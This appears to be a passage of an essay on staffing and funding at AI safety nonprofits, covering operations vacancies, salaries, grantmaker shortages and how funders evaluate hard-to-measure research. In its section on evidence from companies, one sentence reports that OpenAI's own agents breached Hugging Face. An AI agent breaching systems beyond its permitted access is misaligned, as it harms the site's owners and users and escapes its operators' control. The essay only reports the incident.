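Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants last two or three years, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) says that its early AI safety grants gave grantees a lot of flexibility. Restricted or short grants are therefore unlikely to explain vacancies at the organisations it funds most generously, though they could easily explain vacancies at a small group that relies on successive project grants. Kairos's new operations team, which came with a two-year grant, also fits this explanation, but nobody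 seems to have compared staffing at organisations with long and short grants.

### Can low pay look like a lack of talent?

If an organisation offers $120,000 for a job whose best candidates earn $250,000 elsewhere, it will probably report, truthfully, that it can't find anyone suitable, but it would be short of money as much as of people. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes small organisations that can't match the salaries of big technology companies, and so look for people motivated by something other than pay.

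Nonprofits also rarely offer bonuses or shares. The essay on mid-career talent points out that the most capable people often earn more from these than from their salaries, so they give up the largest share of their income by moving to a nonprofit. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* adds that accepting low pay is a poor test of altruism or fitness for a job, because people at different stages of their careers need different amounts, however much they care about the mission.

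But some AI safety nonprofits pay well. In 2024, METR offered $209,000 to $276,000 in its *Head of Operations* advertisement, and $180,000 to $420,000 to research engineers. The top of the engineers' range was 52% higher, perhaps because METR valued research more, or just because AI companies compete harder for engineers. In 2026, Kairos offered $140,000 to $195,000 for senior posts, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

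AI safety and effective altruism organisations of similar size paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles between 2019 and 2023, according to Form 990 salaries collected in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*. Kidd guessed that this was mainly due to differences in funding. He also found that salaries were generally high. His data mostly cover people who earned over $100,000, so they are little help in judging what junior operations staff earn. Low pay may well explain vacancies at some organisations but not at others.

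Even an organisation with cash reserves may hesitate to pay more. Suppose it has ten employees on $150,000 and could hire a good operations director for $200,000 but not for $150,000. If it felt obliged to give everyone else half of that $50,000 increase, the hire would add $300,000 a year to its salary costs rather than $50,000. Its leader might then keep looking at the lower salary, and report in a survey that good operations people are hard to find.

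How much higher pay would help depends on why people apply. Suppose an organisation usually gets two suitable applicants for each post. If most suitable people care mainly about the mission, doubling the salary might raise the average only to 2.2. If pay matters more to them, it might raise the average to four. No study of AI safety hiring seems to have measured how salary affects the number of suitable applicants.

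Coefficient itself routinely hires fewer grantmakers than it planned to, even though it decides how much of its money to spend on staff. In May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. According to the essay on mid-career talent, it paid senior programme officers $250,000 to $400,000 when it was called Open Philanthropy. Low pay and overhead-averse donors are therefore poor explanations for its hiring shortfall. But grantmaking is a different job from operations, and Coefficient may just be very choosy.

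METR's search for a director of operations is harder to interpret. A job board's copy of METR's *Director of Operations* advertisement offers a $10,000 “referral bonus”. Another board dates *Director of Operations* (2025) to August 2025 and still listed it the following spring. METR may have been searching all that time, or the board may not have removed an old listing.

### 670 applicants and an empty post

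Many people apply for jobs at AI safety organisations, which suggests that experienced candidates are not simply scarce. For *New talent is coming to AI safety*, Linnik and Ismaili carried out 25 more interviews, 18 with professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Posts still stayed open for months, and interviewees described employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

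This seems to contradict the 0 to 5 qualified applicants that Kairos and Constellation report, but both can be right, because looking ready for the next stage is a lower bar than meeting every requirement. Imagine 300 applicants, of whom a fifth are competent enough, a fifth are committed enough and a fifth know the field well enough. If these qualities are unrelated, the number who have all three is

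300 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.4

Without the requirement to know the field, it would be 12. The employer has a real shortage in both cases, but much of it comes from a requirement the employer chose.

Whether that requirement is sensible depends on how quickly people can learn about AI safety. Several participants in the first interview study thought a competent senior professional would need only weeks. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and reported a large gain in efficiency. Participants disagreed about whether a newcomer could cope as a research manager.

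80,000 Hours defends the requirement for senior posts because a chief operating officer may have to set a budget around forecasts of AI progress or stand in for the chief executive, and overworked colleagues have little time to teach the basics. It accepts that employers can ask for less in narrower jobs, such as building HR or IT systems. One organisation in the follow-up study found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background did very well. These few anecdotes don't show whether outsiders generally succeed.

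Other requirements are harder to defend. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions about applicants' commitment that instead measured familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. An experienced manager could understand why AI might be dangerous and still fail such a screening. Some job descriptions also combined several unrelated jobs.

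Employers also rely heavily on personal connections. In 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS found that the strongest hiring signal was having worked with a candidate or hearing a trusted colleague recommend them. The interviews were mostly about technical research, so hiring through networks isn't unique to operations. But researchers can earn those recommendations in one of 20 fellowships, while a finance director from a hospital has few comparable ways to become known. So the shortage of operations programmes and the reliance on referrals reinforce each other.

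The same interviews suggest that operations may not be the main constraint on technical groups. MATS found that these groups mostly lacked senior researchers who could supervise others, "even when funding exists". A better operations team could free some of those researchers from administration, but it couldn't teach newcomers how to choose research problems.

### Do founders want managers?

Research carries more prestige than operations in this field. 80,000 Hours warns people who want recognition that they may not enjoy operations work, since outsiders often don't see it. Zurek argues that people in a company or a political party compete to be in charge, whereas in AI safety a researcher can have as much status as a director and fewer worries. Technical jobs also tend to pay better. Many organisers of university AI safety groups might make good programme managers but aim to become researchers.

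This is good evidence that status reduces the supply of managers. The evidence that founders don't want managers is weaker. The reluctant managers in the interview study may be there because founders didn't want to hire anyone else, or because they tried and failed. Zurek points out that outsiders can't see the vacancy when a researcher fills in. The many advertisements for leaders with operations skills suggest that plenty of founders do want help, at least once their organisations have grown. 80,000 Hours reports that some organisations promote junior employees into senior posts because they can't find experienced people who understand the organisation's thinking. One expert it interviewed would accept a candidate with several years' less management experience if that person's judgement could stand in for a leader's.

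Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what founders do with money they can spend freely. If they receive general support and hire a fourth researcher before a first operations manager, the preference is probably theirs. Kairos invested in operations when it got more money, but it is a single case and doesn't do research.

Kairos and Constellation write that the field's bottleneck “isn't funding or ideas, it's people”. This looks mostly right for organisations with large, flexible grants and good salaries, as long as it includes the people whom employers turn away. It is less convincing for a small group with one short grant, which may know an excellent operations manager but be unable to fund her job after the grant ends. 80,000 Hours surveyed people at what it calls top organisations, so its results are little help in estimating how common such small groups are.

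## If safety research is hard to measure, what can funders judge instead?

Critics of the overhead ratio usually tell donors to judge a charity by its results. That is much harder for funders of AI safety research than for donors to a deworming charity, which can at least count the children it treats.

### Disasters that don't happen

Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that safety research is hard to measure partly because the catastrophes it aims to prevent are rare, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. If no catastrophe happens, a funder still can't tell which grants helped to prevent it. Grantmakers therefore rely on indirect signs of progress, and they disagree about those signs because they disagree about how AI will develop. Environmental funders disagree too, but they can measure water quality and carbon dioxide emissions.

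Safety research is also hard to measure for more ordinary reasons. It may take years to prove useful. Researchers mostly share their findings for free, so a company can use one without creating a purchase record or having to tell anyone. Evaluators who test unreleased models may have to keep some of their most useful findings confidential.

It's also unclear what would have happened without a grant. If ten other teams are working on the same problem, one of them might soon have found the same answer. Campos and Schiff recount a long argument over $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI development and so made the world less safe. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money anyway, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Donors to a deworming charity rarely face a dispute over whether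 their money did good or harm.

Researchers may still disagree about the value of safety research even after time has passed. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised researchers who had taken risks on ambitious projects. Another researcher replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done more useful work instead.

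A rough calculation shows how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose a project has a chance s of succeeding and, if it does, a chance u that AI companies use the result. Somebody else would have found the same thing in time with probability c, and using it lowers the risk of catastrophe by d. The expected reduction in risk is then

E = s × u × (1 − c) × d

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, s | 30% | 5% |
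| Chance that companies use it, u | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that somebody else finds it, c | 20% | 90% |
| Reduction in risk if used, d | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Expected reduction, E | 0.12 points | 0.00005 points |

These are invented guesses, but neither column is absurd, and the optimist's answer is 2,400 times the pessimist's. Raising overhead from 10% to 25% makes a result only 20% more expensive. A donor who can't choose between the columns will therefore learn almost nothing from the overhead ratio. If two organisations do nearly the same research, however, most of the uncertain factors cancel, and the donor has good reason to care that one costs 20% more.

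### Attempts at a GiveWell for AI safety

One author at Manifund spent about 20 hours on the problem and described the attempt in *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*. The author sorted more than 50 organisations by how they hoped to help. Some test models or campaign for rules so that companies release only safe ones, some develop techniques to make models safer, and others support this work. The author then focused on safety techniques for superintelligent AI, partly because outsiders find that work hard to follow, and listed 13 nonprofits, six of which were openly seeking donations.

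The project stopped there and produced no estimates of cost-effectiveness. The author was "pretty unsure how to rank" the six. Often the only information available was an organisation's own appeal. Donors also worried that larger funders had turned an organisation down for good reasons, but those funders published little of their reasoning. The author suggested that Manifund collect anonymous opinions from experts, including one-click verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team".

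Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone had published figures such as how far $10 million would reduce the risk of extinction. One person replied that anyone could make a rough estimate, but would have to make up some inputs, and changing those would radically change the answer. A grantmaker who had once worked at GiveWell pointed out that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years, while AI safety research can go in and out of fashion much faster. Manifund's Austin Chen added that people in such a small field share their opinions privately, and that publicly criticizing colleagues takes thick skin. Longview does use private estimates to advise donors who give more than $100,000 a year.

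A week later, Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put numbers on one small part of the field. They chose videos because these were the easiest to measure. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

Q = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is how influential the audience is, Qf is how well the video conveys its message, and Qm is how much the donor agrees with that message. The score is Q divided by the cost of the videos, and good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar.

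Views and lengths come from YouTube, but the three quality factors are matters of judgement. Qa normally ranges from 0.1 to 100 and Qf from 0.01 to 10, so each can change the score by a factor of 1,000.

Trazzi, who makes such videos, calculated a score of 389 for his short clips, compared with the 18 that Abramovitch and Chen had given them. Part of the gap came from how they counted costs. Trazzi counted only four weeks of work under a grant, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted about 13 weeks, most of them unpaid, because otherwise a project could improve its score by not paying anyone. A founder who does the bookkeeping for free lowers an overhead ratio in the same way.

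In April 2026, Chen said that Manifund had no more evaluations like this one in preparation.

### Do funders fall back on ratios or on people?

Funders without results to compare might fall back on easy figures such as overhead, as donors in experiments often do. It is just as plausible that they will trust people who know the field and hardly look at ratios.

The best public description of how such decisions happen is *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped the fund choose grantees four times. To enter the main round, an applicant normally had to win at least $10,000 from a preliminary group of grantmakers. Twelve recommenders then estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation, and Jaan Tallinn and the other funders decided how much money each recommender could allocate. The system took the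 recommenders in turn, giving $1,000 of each one's budget to the applicant that person valued most at that point, until the money ran out.

Under these rules, an applicant needs one or two enthusiastic recommenders more than it needs general approval. A recommender who thinks an applicant's finance team is extravagant can withhold their own budget and lower the average rating, which also counts, but can't veto the grant.

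Recommenders had well over 100 applications to evaluate in 2024, and one person's decisions could direct about $1 million. Mowshowitz, who compared the job to “blitz chess”, read most applications once and usually spent no more than 30 to 60 minutes on the phone even with the organisations he investigated further. He was most confident when he had one signal that was very hard to fake, such as a trusted person on the project or an achievement he could check himself. He admits that this favours insiders.

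Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that the fund's latest round had over 200 applications and that recommenders were nominally supposed to spend only 30 hours in total. That is nine minutes per application, or five to six if meetings took as long as in 2024. Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and AI tools helped, but he thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

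There is also some evidence that funders pay attention to figures that are easy to check. In 2024, other recommenders looked closely at salaries and expenses, while Mowshowitz worried more that nonprofits pay too little to attract good people or let them work productively. But concern about salaries isn't quite the same as aversion to overhead, since much of a research organisation's payroll goes to researchers.

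Other evidence mostly suggests that funders can trust experts. Kim's *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (2026) includes questions about applicants' competence, their references and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to a fund run by Longview, which told donors that they needn't investigate organisations' budgets or track records themselves. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* likewise invites funders to defer to its evaluators. Coefficient Giving also seems willing to spend large sums without countable results. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* discusses its gift to an organisation known for publishing estimates of such results, but Coefficient Giving expected to spend about as much on AI in 2026 without those estimates.

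So the prediction about expert judgement fits professional funders better, though nobody seems to have tested it properly. A researcher could send grantmakers the same application, listing 10% overhead for some and 25% for others, and see whether their decisions differed.

### $30 million per grantmaker

Expert judgement requires experts with enough time. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reported that Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. A new grantmaker would probably handle over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant that money stayed in an account for another year.

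A grantmaker who handles $30 million a year and works 2,000 hours allocates $15,000 an hour. If a grantmaker costs $500,000 a year, including benefits and support, adding a second to share the same $30 million would cover its cost if it made the grants about 1.7% more valuable. Better review looks inexpensive, at least if Coefficient can find the reviewers. More than 1,500 people applied, but Coefficient says it won't hire anyone below its bar, partly because managers are short of time too.

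A commenter on the announcement suggests another constraint, which is that organisations distributing other people's money have to keep their overhead acceptable to the original funder, while their legal and administrative costs grow with the number of grants, whatever their size. If this is right, dislike of overhead could harm AI safety nonprofits indirectly, by keeping their funders understaffed. However, the commenter gives no example, and Coefficient gives other reasons for its staff shortage.

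The shortage of grantmakers doesn't prove that they review applications superficially. The writer Scott Alexander objected that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary recommenders direct millions after a month or two of work. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or the fund should stop. Coefficient's grantmaker replied that much of the new staff's time would go into strategy and finding people to found new organisations, which takes far longer than reviewing applications. Some years earlier, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back, but that he and his colleagues had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

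A Coefficient grantmaker said in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders now investigate grants less rigorously than they did a year earlier. Some applications are also short. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, with an initial application expected to take under an hour. This spares applicants paperwork, but a hurried reviewer will probably look first at the research idea and the people, and may never ask who runs the payroll. That protects organisations from unfair complaints about overhead but also lets weak operations go unnoticed.

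### Papers, placements and other substitutes

Funders who want firmer evidence than reputation can look at what an organisation produces or who uses its work. All the usual measures are somewhat informative, but an organisation can inflate any of them.

| Measure | What it can show | How to inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Researchers finish their work | Split one result into several papers |
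| Citations | Other researchers notice the work | Choose fashionable topics, cite friends |
| Headcount | The organisation can recruit | Hire faster than managers can cope with |
| Researcher placements | Employers want its trainees | Admit people who would have found jobs anyway |
| Use by governments or AI companies | Outsiders find the work useful | Count meetings as influence, avoid unwelcome findings |
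| Peer review | Specialists found no obvious error | Submit safe work to lenient reviewers |
| Milestones | The project is on schedule | Set easy targets |

Applicants respond to incentives like these. After his first round in 2021, Mowshowitz wrote that the fund's process rewarded organisations for asking for a lot of money and telling a simple story that linked them to credible people. In 2024 he saw many applications that did this, and had to adjust his ratings to favour modest requests. By the next year, he wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, everyone seemed eager to double their headcount.

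Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposes to pay twenty people to make videos for three months, and advertises that a dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing time. That may be good value, but viewing time doesn't show whether anybody understood the videos or did anything differently afterwards.

Campos and Schiff note that AI safety researchers often publish on forums without formal peer review, so a funder who counts only reviewed papers will undervalue them. Requiring milestones and preliminary results favours subjects that other people have already made easy to study. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a study of a popular English AI news system with one of systems in a language that has few speakers and no established data. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if it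 always does so, nobody will collect the missing data. Braun similarly thinks AI safety funding discourages ambitious research.

An AI company's use of a group's work is probably harder to fake than a paper count, because someone outside the group has to act on the work. Stan reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate OpenAI's own agents after they breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This is good evidence that OpenAI thought Redwood was competent. But use by companies would be a poor measure for all safety groups, because a company can choose its investigators and may never invite its harshest critics.

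A funder can avoid some of these problems by paying outside specialists to closely read two or three pieces of an organisation's work, picked at random so that the organisation can't choose its best. Funders can also reward success after the fact, when people know more about what mattered. Mowshowitz favours this because a few projects may produce most of the benefit, but says funders have shown little enthusiasm for doing it on a large scale. Such rewards also can't pay the salaries of people who haven't succeeded yet.

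### Checking operations directly

A well-run organisation can spend years on the wrong question, so good operations don't make research worth funding. But once a funder has decided the research is promising, it can check fairly easily whether the organisation is able to carry it out.

Funders can start by asking for a full-cost budget that shows which grant pays for what. This would reveal any shared costs without a funder, like the $350,000 at the invented research nonprofit. Applicants may still leave out positions they think look extravagant, so a funder could also ask for a second version with an extra $100,000 for operations, and ask who currently does the work that money would fund.

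Research time lost to administration is harder to measure, because few researchers keep accurate timesheets. An easier method is to message them at random moments and ask what they are doing. Suppose eight researchers each answer 50 messages, and 20% of the 400 answers describe administrative work. The standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

so the true share is probably between 16% and 24%. Two surveys of this size would probably detect a fall of 9.4 percentage points, the least that justified the extra overhead in the earlier example. The real margin of error would be somewhat wider, since one person's answers tend to be alike. Researchers may also shade their answers if they think a grant depends on them.

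Funders can look at staff turnover, but one departure from a small team means little. If each of four operations employees has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. Three departures in two years would be more worrying, especially if the posts stayed empty for months. Departures among researchers are weaker evidence of problems in operations, because AI companies may have offered them more money.

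An audit tests whether the accounts are reliable, and the auditor may also write to managers about weaknesses in financial controls. Funders should ask to see that letter as well as the accounts. But an ordinary financial audit won't show that researchers spend hours chasing invoices, and it might well miss a faulty login check like the one at METR. An audit may also cost too much for a very small group.

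Reserves show how long an organisation could keep its staff if a grant fell through. A funder should count only unrestricted money that the organisation could spend, which excludes assets such as buildings.

Having several funders may protect an organisation less than it seems to. Chen asked people in the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. An organisation with two funders, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing, has a 1% chance of losing both if their reasons are unrelated, but a 10% chance if both would withdraw only after the same crash.

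Funders can also discourage reserves without meaning to. Mowshowitz warns that donors who give only when an important project is in danger punish organisations that protect their core work or keep their spending low. He recommends not worrying much about modest overfunding, because spare money eases the pressure to keep fundraising. A funder that checks reserves should therefore treat six months' worth as a strength, not as a reason to give less.

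Grantmakers already do some of this informally. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes advising grantees on organisational strategy as part of the job. Grantmakers don't have time for more systematic checks, but some of these could be done by other people. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, grantmaking calls for a rare combination of domain expertise, an eye for talent and strategic judgement. An experienced nonprofit accountant can review budgets, audit letters and reserves without any of these, and accountants seem to be much easier to find. With the organisation's permission, one accountant could share a single review with all its funders, so its staff would have to answer the questions only once.
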